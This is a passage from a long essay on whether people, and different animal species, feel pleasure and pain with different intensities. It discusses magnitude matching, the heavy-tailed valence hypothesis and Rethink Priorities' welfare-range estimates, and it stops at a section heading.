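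Words like "strong" also mean different intensities to different people. As *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* points out, people ask each other whether a taste is strong as if the word named the same intensity for everyone. Suppose "very strong" means a taste of 30 units to Ann and 20 units to Bill, and they share a soup that tastes like 24 units to her and 18 to him. Ann rates it four-fifths of the way to "very strong" and Bill rates it nine-tenths, so Bill's rating is higher although Ann's sensation is stronger. Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk (2006), in *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation*, call this a reversal artifact and say that labelled scales can also shrink a real difference or hide it completely.

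### Matching a taste to a tone

In 1931 the chemist A. L. Fox was bottling a powder called PTC when some of it flew into the air. A colleague remarked on how bitter it was, but Fox tasted nothing. About a quarter of Americans are "nontasters" like him. In *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals*, Bartoshuk (2000) describes how she and her colleagues also found large differences among the other three-quarters. They used a related chemical, PROP, and called people who find it extremely bitter *supertasters*.

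To compare these groups, Bartoshuk needed a method that didn't depend on what anyone meant by "strong". She used *magnitude matching*, which Lawrence Marks and J. C. Stevens had developed. It works like this:

1. Each participant rates the intensity of some tastes and some tones. She can use any numbers she likes, as long as a sensation twice as intense gets a number twice as large.
2. The experimenter multiplies all of her numbers by whatever factor turns her rating of a chosen tone into 10.
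3. The experimenter compares the groups' average ratings of the taste.

If Ann gives the tone a 5 and the taste a 20, her adjusted rating for the taste is 40. If Bill gives the tone a 50 and the taste a 100, his is 20. Bill used much bigger numbers, but the taste was four times as intense as the tone for Ann and only twice as intense for him.

In another version, participants adjust the tone themselves. Bartoshuk asked supertasters and other people to rate the sweetness of a Coke. Everyone rated it slightly above medium on an ordinary scale. She then asked them to turn up a tone until it was as loud as the Coke was sweet. The supertasters stopped at 90 decibels and the others at 80. An increase of ten decibels makes a sound seem about twice as loud, so the Coke was apparently about twice as sweet to the supertasters.

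The method only requires the two groups to hear the tone equally well on average, which they will if hearing has nothing to do with the ability to taste PROP. Ann and Bill can hear it differently. Bartoshuk doubts that anyone will ever find a standard that all people perceive identically.

Salt, an earlier standard, failed this test. In the 1970s Bartoshuk and a student compared the bitterness of PTC with the saltiness of salt, believing the two were unrelated. When researchers later compared salt with tones, salt at first seemed to taste equally strong to everyone. But they had mixed PROP tastings in among the tones, and the bitterness had probably made the tones seem louder to people who could taste it. When they left PROP until last, they found that salt tastes stronger to supertasters too. Measuring bitterness against salt had therefore made the differences between people look smaller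 than they were.

The anatomy of the tongue provides some evidence that doesn't depend on people's own ratings. Supertasters have more fungiform papillae, the small mushroom-shaped bumps that hold taste buds. Snyder and colleagues report that the number of papillae correlates well with taste intensity when researchers measure intensity by magnitude matching, but poorly when they use scales with a few labelled categories.

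The Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports* objects to giving up the older scales, arguing that all methods are flawed in some way, so it is arbitrary to reject this one for being imperfect. But some flaws are worse than others. Bartoshuk describes a study in which the same panel rated the sweetness of sugar on two scales, one with nine points that stopped at "extremely" and one that went up to the strongest sensation imaginable. Sweetness ratings rose with the ability to taste PROP on the second scale (a correlation of 0.32), but not significantly on the first (0.09).

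### From sweetness to pleasure

Doubling the sweetness of a Coke does not necessarily double how pleasant it is. Supertasters get more bitterness from vegetables and more creaminess from fat, and Snyder and colleagues link tasting the bitter compound PROP intensely with eating fewer vegetables and avoiding fatty food. For these people, stronger sensations often seem to be less pleasant.

Researchers have tried to apply the method to pleasure itself. Earlier comparisons suggested that people with obesity like sweet things no more than others do, but like fat more. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006), in *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity*, object that those comparisons used labels such as "extremely", whose meaning depends on a person's experience of the food. *Enhanced sweet taste perception in obesity*, a joint analysis of several studies, found that people with obesity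 rated sugar solutions sweeter than other people did, but not more pleasant. These findings don't show how many times more one person enjoys a pudding than another person does. Bartoshuk writes in *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* that "we still have a ways to go".

Even so, magnitude matching could reveal differences in intensity that choices can't. Omar, who enjoys everything a thousand times as much as Nina, makes the same choices as she does. But if his hearing is ordinary, he should match the pleasure of his bath to a much louder sound than she does. Loudness doubles with about every ten decibels, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes about 100 decibels. If Nina matches her bath to a tone of 60 decibels, Omar would need one of about 160, which could burst his eardrums. The method would miss the difference between them only if he also heard sounds a thousand times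 as intensely as she does.

This assumes that people can judge whether a bath is as pleasant as a tone is loud. They might instead match positions within each range, so that Omar would match a bath halfway up his range of pleasure to a tone halfway up his range of loudness. Nina would do the same, and we wouldn't detect the thousandfold difference. Marks and Stevens tested something similar with lights and tones. When they left out the loudest tones, people still matched the remaining tones to much the same lights, and didn't stretch them to cover the whole range of brightness. This suggests that people don't just match positions within the range an experiment presents. But we can't run the same test on the range of pleasures someone has felt over a lifetime, because we can't change that range.

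Snyder and colleagues describe a simpler tool, a rating scale whose top is the strongest sensation of any kind. There is also a two-sided version for liking and disliking. For taste, the scale gives results similar to those from tones. But like the zero-one rule, it would not show the difference between Nina and Omar, because both would give a bath the same rating.

### A hundredfold range

Other researchers have asked how wide each person's own range of intensity is. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense human pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, that the same is true of pains, and that these extremes are common enough to matter for policy. They contrast this with "constrained valence", the view that the range is at most tenfold or that anything beyond that is extremely rare.

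In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, so the richest person in a town may well be twice as rich as the next richest, but the tallest man is never twice as tall as the second tallest. On the heavy-tailed hypothesis, the intensity of people's feelings is distributed more like wealth than like height.

This is a claim about each person's range and doesn't imply that people's ranges differ. Everyone could have the same hundredfold range. A range that wide does make large differences between lives more likely, because somebody who never reached the top would miss a great deal.

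The claim also depends on what counts as the mildest pleasure. We can easily get any ratio by choosing a faint enough pleasure as the baseline, so the hypothesis is interesting only if the baseline is definite, such as the faintest pleasure a person can notice.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite studies of macaque brains, where most bursts of activity, called neuronal avalanches, are small but a few are enormous. Pleasure might follow the same pattern, although a large avalanche could also have a function unrelated to feeling. They also mention experiences such as torture or heroin, which most people have never had but would expect to be extremely intense.

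Much of their other evidence comes from people who designed pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt let insects sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. He says that ten honey bee stings (level 2) equal one harvester ant sting (level 3), and that ten of those equal one bullet ant sting (level 4). A level 4 sting would then be a thousand times as painful as a level 1. Patients with cluster headaches, an exceptionally painful condition, use a scale on which 10 is ten times as bad as 5. If each point on that scale multiplies the pain by the same amount, going from 1 to 10 multiplies it by only about 63. Both scales are at least consistent with a very wide range of pain, but neither measures pleasure.

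Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, connects these scales with Weber's law, the rule that the smallest difference we can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. For example, someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 105 can only just tell 200 grams from about 210. One explanation is that our senses compress the stimulus, so each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the feeling. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that for pleasure and pain, the feeling itself doubles and we compress it when we compare or report it. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so we can't use the ratings to tell which is right.

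On the other side, intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection should have made them only as strong as they need to be to get us to act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many separate sources of pleasure influence decisions and rarely all occur at once, so the brain needs a large reserve capacity for the times when they do. That is plausible, but the reserve may not be very large. If the sources add up, ten ordinary pleasures at once would be ten times as intense as one, not a hundred times.

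They also try to show that a hundredfold range is more than a choice of units. They imagine an experimenter who raises a participant's pleasure very gradually and counts each change the participant notices. They say the participant would notice many more steps before reaching her limit if the heavy-tailed hypothesis is true. But as with Edgeworth's unit, the count depends on how small a change she can notice as well as on her range, and Bartoshuk reports that noticeable steps don't add equal amounts of sensation. Gómez-Emilsson (2022) himself suggests in *Review of Log Scales* that each step multiplies the feeling by a constant. If the constant is 1.1, a tenfold range has about 24 steps and a hundredfold range about 48. Somebody with a tenfold range who could notice changes half as large would notice almost as many steps as somebody with a hundredfold range.

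### Ninety-seven people's best experiences

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose five ways to test the hypothesis with surveys. Researchers could ask:

- how many times as intense someone's most intense experience was as her mildest (most people should say more than a hundred);
- whether the gap between her most intense and her average experience is larger, as a ratio, than the gap between average and mild;
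- how many times as intense her best experience was as her second best;
- whether people's answers fit a heavy-tailed distribution better than a bell curve;
- how far apart the mildest and most intense experiences she can imagine are.

So far they have tried the third and fourth, using a pilot survey that Gómez-Emilsson ran in 2019 for the Qualia Research Institute, a consciousness research group in San Francisco. He recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $1.75 each. He received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots, including one that answered a question about the best experience of the participant's life with advice on how to write a good essay about personal experience.

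The remaining 97 people, aged 21 to 64, named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated each from 0 to 10 with a slider, and wrote about the most extreme ones. Falling in love (42 mentions) and the birth of a child (41) were the most common pleasures, well ahead of marriage (21) and sex (19). Four people mentioned the drug MDMA, and four mentioned winnings from games of chance.

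The survey also asked how many times better the best experience was than the second best. The median answer was two, as it was for the worst pains. In a sample of 77 that excluded ambiguous or inconsistent answers, at least three-quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that about six doublings would be enough to get from the mildest pleasure to one a hundred times as intense, but it would take nearly seven, since 2⁶ is 64.

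But the gap between a person's best and second-best experiences may not be typical of the gaps between their other experiences. A woman's best experience might be worth 10 units and her second best 5, with all her other pleasures between 5 and 1. Her best would be twice as good as her second best, matching the median answer, but her whole range would be only tenfold. We would have to ask about the rest of a person's pleasures to know whether their range spans six or seven doublings.

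Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who could remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. The simulations matched the survey answers better when the experiences came from a heavy-tailed distribution than from a bell curve. But the researchers first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests how unevenly the ratios were spread, not how large they were. The spread could be uneven simply because a few people say "twenty times" about a difference similar to one that most people would call "twice".

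Comparing two answers from the same person shows how unreliable the numbers are. If she rates her best experience 10 and her second best 8, the ratio is 1.25, yet she may say that the best was twice as good. For pleasure, 88 per cent of respondents described a larger ratio than their ratings implied. Either people understate the gaps between extreme feelings on the slider, or they exaggerate when asked "how many times?" Gómez-Emilsson and Percy favour the first explanation. They suggest that the scale has a "kink", with roughly equal steps up to 8 or 9 and much larger ones in the last point or two. They may be right, but the survey can't rule out exaggeration, and they suggest that future surveys test whether respondents tend to exaggerate and whether they can judge ratios in general.

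"Twice as good" may also mean different things to different people. The survey didn't specify whether "best" meant the best minute of someone's life or the best month. A father who says his daughter's birth was twice as good as his wedding may be comparing two moments, two days, or how much the two events matter to him. He may also be ignoring duration, as the colonoscopy patients did. Bad memories also tend to fade faster than good ones.

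Another problem is that the sample was small and consisted of people who had chosen to do this task for pay. The 2023 article says respondents needed a master's qualification and describes them as highly educated. But according to the 2019 write-up, "Masters" is a status Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a good record, and Gómez-Emilsson required it for only 90 of the 110 responses. He also admits he botched the wording of one of the ratio questions and describes the study as lacking scientific rigour.

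Gómez-Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute, which promotes the idea that pleasure and pain are heavy-tailed. The institute paid the study's respondents and approved its ethics, and the 2023 article's acknowledgments list David Pearce as an inspiration for the work. In his 2022 review, Gómez-Emilsson writes that people can now justifiably assume the general picture is roughly correct, but the survey alone doesn't justify that confidence, at least about pleasure.

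### Seizures, meditation and Jo Cameron

If some human pleasures are vastly more intense than the ones most people know, a survey of 97 people could easily miss them. Gómez-Emilsson describes a rare form of epilepsy in which seizures cause ecstasy. When the researcher Fabienne Picard asked patients about such seizures, a 64-year-old woman described an "immense joy" that was "above physical sensations". A 53-year-old teacher instead emphasized feeling "very, very conscious", and a 37-year-old man said he felt sheltered from anything negative.

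In a passage that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, says that a few seconds of this bliss are worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, each second of the seizure is worth two years, or about 63 million ordinary seconds. That ratio would be striking if anyone had really made the trade, but people say they would give ten years of their lives for all sorts of things, and they never have to do it.

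Some Buddhist meditators report states of deep absorption called *jhanas*. Gómez-Emilsson quotes one description in which pleasant sensations in the body grow until they explode into ecstasy, and any pain in the legs disappears. The higher jhanas are supposedly more refined, which may not mean more intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also cite a 2013 case study that used brain scans to examine the reward system during ecstatic meditation. This evidence makes it more credible that the pleasure is real, but it doesn't show how much pleasure a given level of brain activity corresponds to.

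Reports about drugs can also mislead us if we treat them as measures of pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson says that people who have taken a strong dose of 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, usually describe the experience as at least a hundred times as intense as ordinary life. But they are describing the intensity and "quantity" of consciousness, which could also be high in a terrifying experience.

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, has a mutation affecting a gene called FAAH, which normally helps break down anandamide, a chemical messenger involved in pain and mood. She feels little pain or anxiety, and she said giving birth "felt like a tickle". Her case suggests that a person can lack much of the unpleasant half of the human range of feeling and otherwise live a normal life.

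Cameron's case doesn't suggest that her pleasures are unusually intense. A person's usual mood and her best moments can vary separately. On a scale from −10 to +10, Cameron might spend most days at +4 and never go above +7, while someone with ecstatic seizures might spend most days at −2 and occasionally reach +10. Cameron could still have much the better life, because ordinary days add up and seizures last only seconds. But to show that people differ in how intense pleasure can get, we would need evidence about her best moments, which a painless childbirth doesn't provide.

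### How far apart are people?

People almost certainly differ in how intensely they feel. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite research in which paracetamol dulled people's evaluations of both pleasant and unpleasant things, and in which some patients on antidepressants reported blunted emotions. If a common painkiller can slightly weaken feelings, natural differences between brains probably make some people feel less intensely than others.

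People with severe anhedonia, a loss of pleasure that often accompanies depression, may feel almost nothing when they eat a favourite meal or see a friend. Someone else's pleasure in the same meal could be a thousand times as intense without being intense by other people's standards.

Supertasters experience sweetness roughly twice as intensely as other people. This is the best-measured difference among people who can enjoy things normally, but it is a difference in taste rather than pleasure. Differences of two or three times in how much people enjoy the same bath or concert would fit what we know, and tenfold differences are possible. No research on ordinary people comes close to showing that one person could enjoy a bath a thousand times as much as another. Ecstatic seizures and jhanas might go well beyond the usual human maximum, but so far we have only descriptions of them, and a person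 would probably call the greatest joy of her life indescribable whether it was three times or three thousand times as intense as her previous best.

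## Do other animals feel more or less intensely than humans?

People with nearly identical brains may differ two- or threefold in how much they enjoy the same bath. A pig's brain is less like ours, and a bee's much less, so it would be surprising if every species felt things with the same intensity. Jason Schukraft examined the question in *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* (2020) for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors, some of whom must choose between helping hens and helping fish.

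Schukraft first asked what strength of feeling natural selection would likely produce, then how an animal's intelligence and emotions might change that strength, and finally whether scientists could measure it in the brain, the body or behaviour.

He also distinguishes the feelings an animal could have from those that are normal for its species. In his example, pigs and chickens could both reach any point from −100 to +100, but pigs normally stay between −90 and +90 and chickens between −10 and +10. A chicken might need a drug designed for its brain to reach +100. The two species would then have the same hedonic range, although pigs would usually have much stronger feelings.

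### What natural selection would favour

Feelings presumably evolved because they get animals to do things that help them survive and breed. A deer that is both hungry and frightened can decide whether to keep grazing by weighing one feeling against the other. Animals also learn from their feelings, so one that has burned its nose on something tends to avoid it afterwards.

Some people think very simple animals barely feel at all. Schukraft quotes the activist Matt Ball, who says an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft objects that such faint feelings would motivate insects poorly, so they would have given insects no advantage.

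This objection overlooks that Omar and Nina make the same choices even though his feelings are a thousand times as strong as hers. If we divided every feeling an insect has by a thousand, it would still prefer nectar to hunger, and by the same ratio. Schukraft considers this reply and answers that intense pain and strong motivation normally go together, and that anyone who thinks they don't in insects must explain how the two became separated. But we know about this connection only from comparing feelings within one mind. The fact that a woman's worst pains move her more than her mild ones doesn't mean that a fly that struggles as hard as she does is in as much pain.

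A better reason to doubt that feelings could be arbitrarily faint is that nerve cells are noisy. They sometimes fire at random, so a signal needs some minimum strength to avoid getting lost. We don't know how much feeling a signal of that strength produces.

Simple animals might need stronger feelings than ours. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that if pain exists to teach, a creature that learns slowly may need more of it. Schukraft similarly argues that because very intense feelings are distracting, natural selection should make feelings only as strong as learning requires, and a clever animal can learn from weaker ones. He calls this entirely speculative, because learning may depend more on how regularly two things occur together than on how strong the feeling is. A rat that feels slightly sick every time it eats a certain berry may learn to avoid it as well as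 a rat that was violently sick once.

Animals that learn slowly may also have little use for what they learn. Some researchers think that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain, because an insect with a week to live gains little from learning that a certain leaf is slightly bad for it. It would still benefit from a warning that it was about to die. By the same reasoning, larvae might feel less than adults, since most larvae die before adulthood. Schukraft mentions a study on fruit flies that treats larvae and adults as processing harmful stimuli in the same way. This may be evidence that larvae don't feel less, or the study may only assume that the processing is the same.

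On the other hand, a creature with few decisions to make may need only weak feelings. If a worm does little except feed, flee and stay put, a few mild signals will do, as long as they are ranked in the right order. Strong signals probably also use more energy, because more intense pain in humans tends to go with wider activity in the nervous system, and active nerve cells use energy. If a slight discomfort gets a fly off a hot surface as fast as agony would, we should expect the fly to have evolved the slight discomfort. The speed of its escape may depend on how little heat triggers it, rather than on how intense the discomfort is.

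This argument is persuasive about nerve signals, which use a measurable amount of energy. Nobody has measured how much energy a feeling takes, and a small brain might be able to produce intense feelings with very little.

An animal's way of life may matter as much as its brain. Predators prefer injured prey, so evolution would favor prey animals that hide pain better or have a higher tolerance for it. Only higher tolerance would mean that they feel less, and, as Browning found with her otters, we can't tell which it is from outward signs alone. Highly social animals may instead have become more sensitive to pain. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal argue that, because visible distress brings help, some things hurt humans, and perhaps our domestic animals, that don't hurt most mammals.

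Schukraft concludes that no species is likely to have only extremely faint feelings, and that none is likely to have only extremely strong ones, because an animal overwhelmed by every itch couldn't get anything done. These limits seem sensible, but both depend on how feelings affect behaviour. If "overwhelming" means that a feeling drowns out an animal's other feelings, then the upper limit doesn't rule out Omar's multiplier any more than the lower one does.

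### The lobster in the pot

Some people argue that intense agony may be common among fish, crabs, shrimp and insects. The most direct evidence is that these animals often behave as though they were in agony. A suffocating fish thrashes. A lobster dropped into boiling water struggles much as a person would, and its nervous system stays highly active for some time. If aliens reacted this way to being boiled, we would probably take it as a reason to stop.

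People have also been wrong before about which beings can feel. As late as the 1980s, many scientists and doctors thought that animals weren't conscious, and some thought the same of newborn babies. Many people believed that fish lacked *nociceptors*, the nerve endings that respond to injury, until researchers found them in 2002.

This record is a good reason to take the lobster's pain seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how intense that pain is. The doctors were wrong about whether babies felt anything, and they hadn't estimated how strongly babies felt. The lobster's struggling doesn't show how intense its pain is either. It might be a reflex with no feeling behind it, or it might accompany the worst pain a lobster can have, which could still be much milder than the worst a human can have.

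Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals, has explored the idea that an animal with a tiny brain, such as a fly, could feel terrible pain when only a few of its neurons fire, because those few would be a large share of its total. Schukraft replies that this works only if pain depends on the proportion of pain neurons firing and small brains are more likely to have a high proportion firing at once. He says he knows of little evidence for either claim.

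Pearce has suggested that a species with more pain cells than humans, or more densely packed ones, might suffer more than we do. If so, we should worry about the brains with the biggest or most crowded pain centres, whereas Tomasik's idea implies that we should worry about the smallest brains. Both ideas need a rule for working out the intensity of feeling from the cells, and neither man has one. Pearce's argument that more of the right molecules would mean more happiness lacked a similar rule.

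A last argument for widespread agony is that we understand consciousness too poorly to be confident that simple creatures suffer only mildly. That's true, but for the same reason we should be equally wary of concluding that they suffer intensely. People who argue for widespread agony generally accept this, and claim only that the possibility is serious enough to investigate.

### A woman at the dentist and a dog at the vet

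Intelligence can strengthen a feeling or weaken it, so cleverer animals don't necessarily feel more. A woman at the dentist may suffer less than her dog does at the vet, because she knows why the dentist is drilling and when he will finish. But she may also have spent the previous week dreading the appointment, which the dog did not.

Schukraft considers several mental abilities and finds this pattern in most of them. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argues that animals with little sense of time may suffer more, because they can't comfort themselves with the thought that a pain will end. She thinks animals with a rudimentary sense of time may be worst off, since they can dread a pain but can't look past it. Being able to direct attention probably helps, since people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information also tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments. A sense of justice may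 make pain worse, since people judge pain to be more severe when they consider it unfair.

Schukraft concludes that "cognitive sophistication" is a loose collection of traits with different effects, so we shouldn't expect intensity simply to rise or fall with it. That seems right, and it removes one common reason for thinking that humans feel most intensely.

Schukraft is more willing to believe that a richer emotional life widens an animal's range of intensity. Love, grief and pride add highs and lows, and they can combine with physical feelings. A mother holding her baby for the first time, for example, feels love as well as the pleasure of warm skin. Schukraft cites a survey in which people with severe depression had lost about 80 per cent of their wellbeing, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain. But the survey measured general wellbeing, and depression can last all day,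 so the result doesn't show that the worst moments of depression are worse than the worst moments of pain.

An animal that feels more kinds of emotion doesn't necessarily feel more intensely. Someone who learned to enjoy twenty new mild cheeses would have more varied pleasures, but their most intense pleasure might be no stronger than before. A new emotion widens an animal's range of intensity only if it is stronger than anything the animal could already feel, or if it makes the animal's strongest existing feelings more intense.

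### Similar brains and no common measure

Schukraft's firmest conclusion is that we have more reason to believe that humans and other mammals have roughly similar ranges of intensity than to believe that the human range is much wider. Many brain areas are involved in human pleasure and pain, and most of them have similar functions in other mammals. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that the basic chemistry of emotion is essentially the same in all mammals.

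This is decent evidence that a pig has the same basic kinds of feeling as we do, but weaker evidence about how intense those feelings are. Similar brains can still differ in intensity, and the differences in taste that Bartoshuk measured occur among humans, whose brains are far more alike than a human's and a pig's. Still, as with Omar and Nina, similar wiring makes a thousandfold difference hard to believe.

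Birds, fish and insects have been studied less and are less similar to us. Ideally, we could measure something in the nervous system that indicated the same amount of feeling in any animal, but Schukraft says that no good objective measure of this kind exists. He finds the gamma rhythm the most promising candidate. This is a fast electrical rhythm in the brain, with 30 to 150 cycles a second. In humans it varies with how much pain people report, and similar rhythms seem to track pain in mice and rats.

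Suppose the rhythm doubles in strength when a mouse goes from mild to bad pain, and does the same in a person. It would then be a good measure of pain in each, but we still couldn't say that the same reading meant equally intense pain in both.

Behavioural measures have the same limitation. Researchers have scales for scoring pain from the facial expressions of rats, mice, rabbits, horses and piglets, but they have no way to convert a horse's score into a rabbit's. They have also tested how much work an animal will do for a reward, or how strong a shock it will tolerate. A hen that pushes a heavier door to reach a nest than to reach another hen wants the nest more at that moment. But her effort can't be compared directly with a pig's, and, as with Berridge's rats, she may want something more than she enjoys it.

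Bodily signs such as heart rate and sweating have done no better. Even when a computer weighs several signs together, the results aren't yet reliable enough for doctors to use on human patients, who, unlike other animals, can say whether the results are right.

### Four levels or forty

We have no direct measure of how intensely an animal feels. According to the Welfare Footprint framework, which estimates how many hours farmed animals spend in pains and pleasures of different strengths, an animal's resolution (how many degrees of feeling it can distinguish) should not be used as a substitute. The framework treats resolution and range (how intense feelings can get) as separate traits, either of which may have evolved without the other.

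Two hypothetical species of fish both have pleasures ranging from 0 to 12. The first can distinguish four levels, at 3, 6, 9 and 12, while the second can distinguish forty, at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 12. At their happiest, the two fish feel equally good, but Edgeworth, who measured pleasure by counting noticeable steps, would have to conclude that the second feels ten times as much pleasure.

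A third species might also have forty levels, but with each only 0.03 above the last, so its greatest pleasure would be 1.2. If we counted levels, we would rank it ten times above the first fish, even though its greatest pleasure would be a tenth as intense.

In real brains, how finely an animal distinguishes levels of intensity might be linked to how wide a range it can feel. An animal that evolves a larger brain and begins to make finer distinctions could fit the new levels between the old extremes or push the extremes outwards. If the extremes usually move outwards, finer distinctions would be some evidence of a wider range. No one has shown that they do, and both changes would probably need more nerve cells and more energy, so we couldn't tell which had happened just by finding that a nervous system has more cells or uses more energy.

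A simple animal's feelings could therefore be either mild or intense, and either coarse or finely graded. Human feelings are intense and finely graded, and humans are the only species whose combination we can be sure of. Intense and coarse feelings would be the most worrying combination, since a shrimp that had them might go straight from feeling fine to feeling dreadful. Graded behaviour can help us detect how finely an animal's feelings are graded. If a crab responds to five strengths of shock in five different ways, it can presumably tell at least five levels apart, although it might do so without feeling them. Its behaviour also wouldn't show how bad the fifth level felt.

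The framework's categories run into this problem. A word such as "excruciating" is meant to stand for the same intensity in a shrimp as in a human, if shrimps can feel anything so bad. But one sign the framework uses to identify severe pain is that it takes priority over nearly everything else the animal might do, and that depends on how the pain compares with the animal's other feelings. The framework also uses many other signs, and its assumption that animals can reach human intensities is meant to be temporary.

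### Counting traits

In 2023 a team at Rethink Priorities, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, estimated the *welfare ranges* of eleven farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states of welfare it can be in, and the team gave it as a fraction of the human range. They assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. On that assumption, a welfare range of 0.5 means roughly that an animal's best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's.

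Rethink Priorities couldn't measure the intensity of animals' feelings, so it looked for traits that might go with it. If feelings carry information and help animals decide and learn, an animal that does more of these things might have a wider range of intensity. *The Welfare Range Table* gathers evidence on more than 90 such traits, including parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to earn a reward and switch to something else.

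The simplest way to turn the traits into a number is to add them up. If humans had forty of the traits on a list and some animal had ten, its range would be a quarter of ours. The team built several models because they didn't know which way of combining the evidence was right. One used neuron counts. Another, the "undiluted experiences" model, allowed for simpler animals feeling more intensely than humans, on the theory that they can't soften a bad experience by putting it in context.

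They left out one model that treated all species as having equal ranges because they thought critics could accuse it of favouring animals. They left out another, based on quantitative data, because it had too many gaps. Two more were dropped because they needed assumptions that went beyond the rest of the project. One of these used just noticeable differences, Edgeworth's unit.

The team then ran many simulations of each model. Each simulation randomly treated every uncertain trait as present or absent in the animal, using odds based on the literature. The team pooled the results into one spread of estimates, adjusted these for how fast the animal might experience time, and scaled them down to account for the chance that it isn't conscious. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the technical document, gives pigs an average probability of consciousness of about 93 per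 cent, chickens 88 per cent and bees 47 per cent.

These are the published figures for four of the species, with the human range set at 1:

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The intervals deserve more attention than the medians. A shrimp might feel nothing, or its feelings might be somewhat more intense than ours. The octopus has a median of 0.213 and an interval from 0.004 to 1.471, so we can't tell whether it enjoys its crab more than the woman enjoys her sandwich.

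The medians are also easy to misread because they are scaled by the chance that the animal is conscious. Suppose an insect had a one-in-two chance of being conscious and, if conscious, a range of 0.14. Its scaled figure would be 0.07, close to the figure for bees. But the insect would either have feelings 14 per cent as intense as a human's or have none, not feelings 7 per cent as intense.

Fischer's team call the numbers placeholders, and their own beliefs differ from the table. The median for pigs is about nine times that for salmon, yet the team think it 70 per cent likely that, if all the farmed vertebrates they studied are conscious, their ranges are within a factor of two of one another. They suspect that fish score low largely because fewer people have studied them. They also think it 65 per cent likely that humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another, and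 60 per cent likely that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates.

The team later revised the work for a book. Fischer (2024), in *Weighing animal welfare*, combines three models. He and his colleagues gave 60 per cent of the weight to a simple addition of traits, 30 per cent to a model based on neurons and 10 per cent to the assumption that every conscious species has the same range. For shrimp, after allowing for the chance that they aren't conscious, the three models give about 6.6 per cent, 0.035 per cent and 40 per cent of the human range. The weighted average is

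0.6 × 6.6 + 0.3 × 0.035 + 0.1 × 40 ≈ 8 per cent.

The median for shrimp is about 5 per cent, up from 3 per cent in the earlier estimates.

Half of that 8 per cent comes from the equality model, which has only a tenth of the weight and was left out of the earlier version because it was considered too generous to animals. If the team had moved 20 points of weight from the neuron model to the equality model, the average for shrimp would have doubled to 16 per cent. Nobody has data that could show which weights are right.

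### Bees, salmon and bookkeeping

Bees score higher than salmon, which looked wrong even to Fischer's team. Rethink Priorities replies that bees are very impressive, that people may be biased towards animals with backbones, and that the two intervals overlap a great deal. The team let the result stand because they had no principled way to adjust it. This was honest, because adjusting scores until they look right reproduces the opinions people started with.

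Critics also point out that the method records most traits as present or absent, so a hen leading her chicks around a yard and a couple putting three children through university both count as showing parental care. The team accept this. They say they could perhaps grade reversal learning by counting how many attempts an animal needs, but that any scale for parental care would probably be biased towards humans.

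Missing evidence can bias the estimates upward or downward. Researchers seldom publish proof that an animal lacks a trait, so the table records few traits as definitely absent, and critics say that this makes the estimates too high. Fischer's team answer that they treated gaps as evidence against the animals, and that scientists who investigate the gaps will probably find at least some of the traits. They would accept lowering the estimates by a quarter or a half for this reason, but not by 90 per cent. Their answer is partly fair, but treating gaps this way also means that a species' estimated range can widen just because zoologists study it more.

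A more basic objection is that the traits may have little to do with intensity. An animal that can be anxious, for example, has one more way to feel bad, but if anxiety only replaces its other feelings, its worst moment may be no worse. The team share some of these doubts. They kept every trait that mattered on some reasonable theory because they had no independent way to check which ones affect intensity.

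Even a perfect list of traits wouldn't determine how to combine them. In the example where humans had forty traits and the animal had ten, adding them made the human range four times as wide as the animal's. If each of the thirty extra traits instead multiplied the range by 1.1, the human range would be about 17 times as wide (1.1³⁰). If each doubled it, the human range would be about a billion times as wide (2³⁰). Doubling is hard to believe, but the list of traits is the same in all three cases. Like Ruth's ratings of her evenings, trait counts can at best put the ranges in order, without measuring how much wider one is than another.

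The method may also limit how far an animal's figure can exceed ours. If a list contains only abilities that humans have, no animal can score higher than humans by adding them up. The figures above 1 come from considerations such as faster perception and undiluted experiences. The absence of upper figures much above 1 therefore partly reflects how the models were built, and is only weak evidence that humans are among the animals that feel most intensely.

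When Fischer announced the book in *New Open Access Book*, he stood by the claim that the worst pains of many farmed animals are probably nearly as intense as ours. The book's website, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, calls its results tentative. Pigs and other mammals have brains similar to ours, which supports his claim independently of the trait counts, but the evidence for shrimp and bees is mostly the trait counts themselves.

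### What about pleasure?

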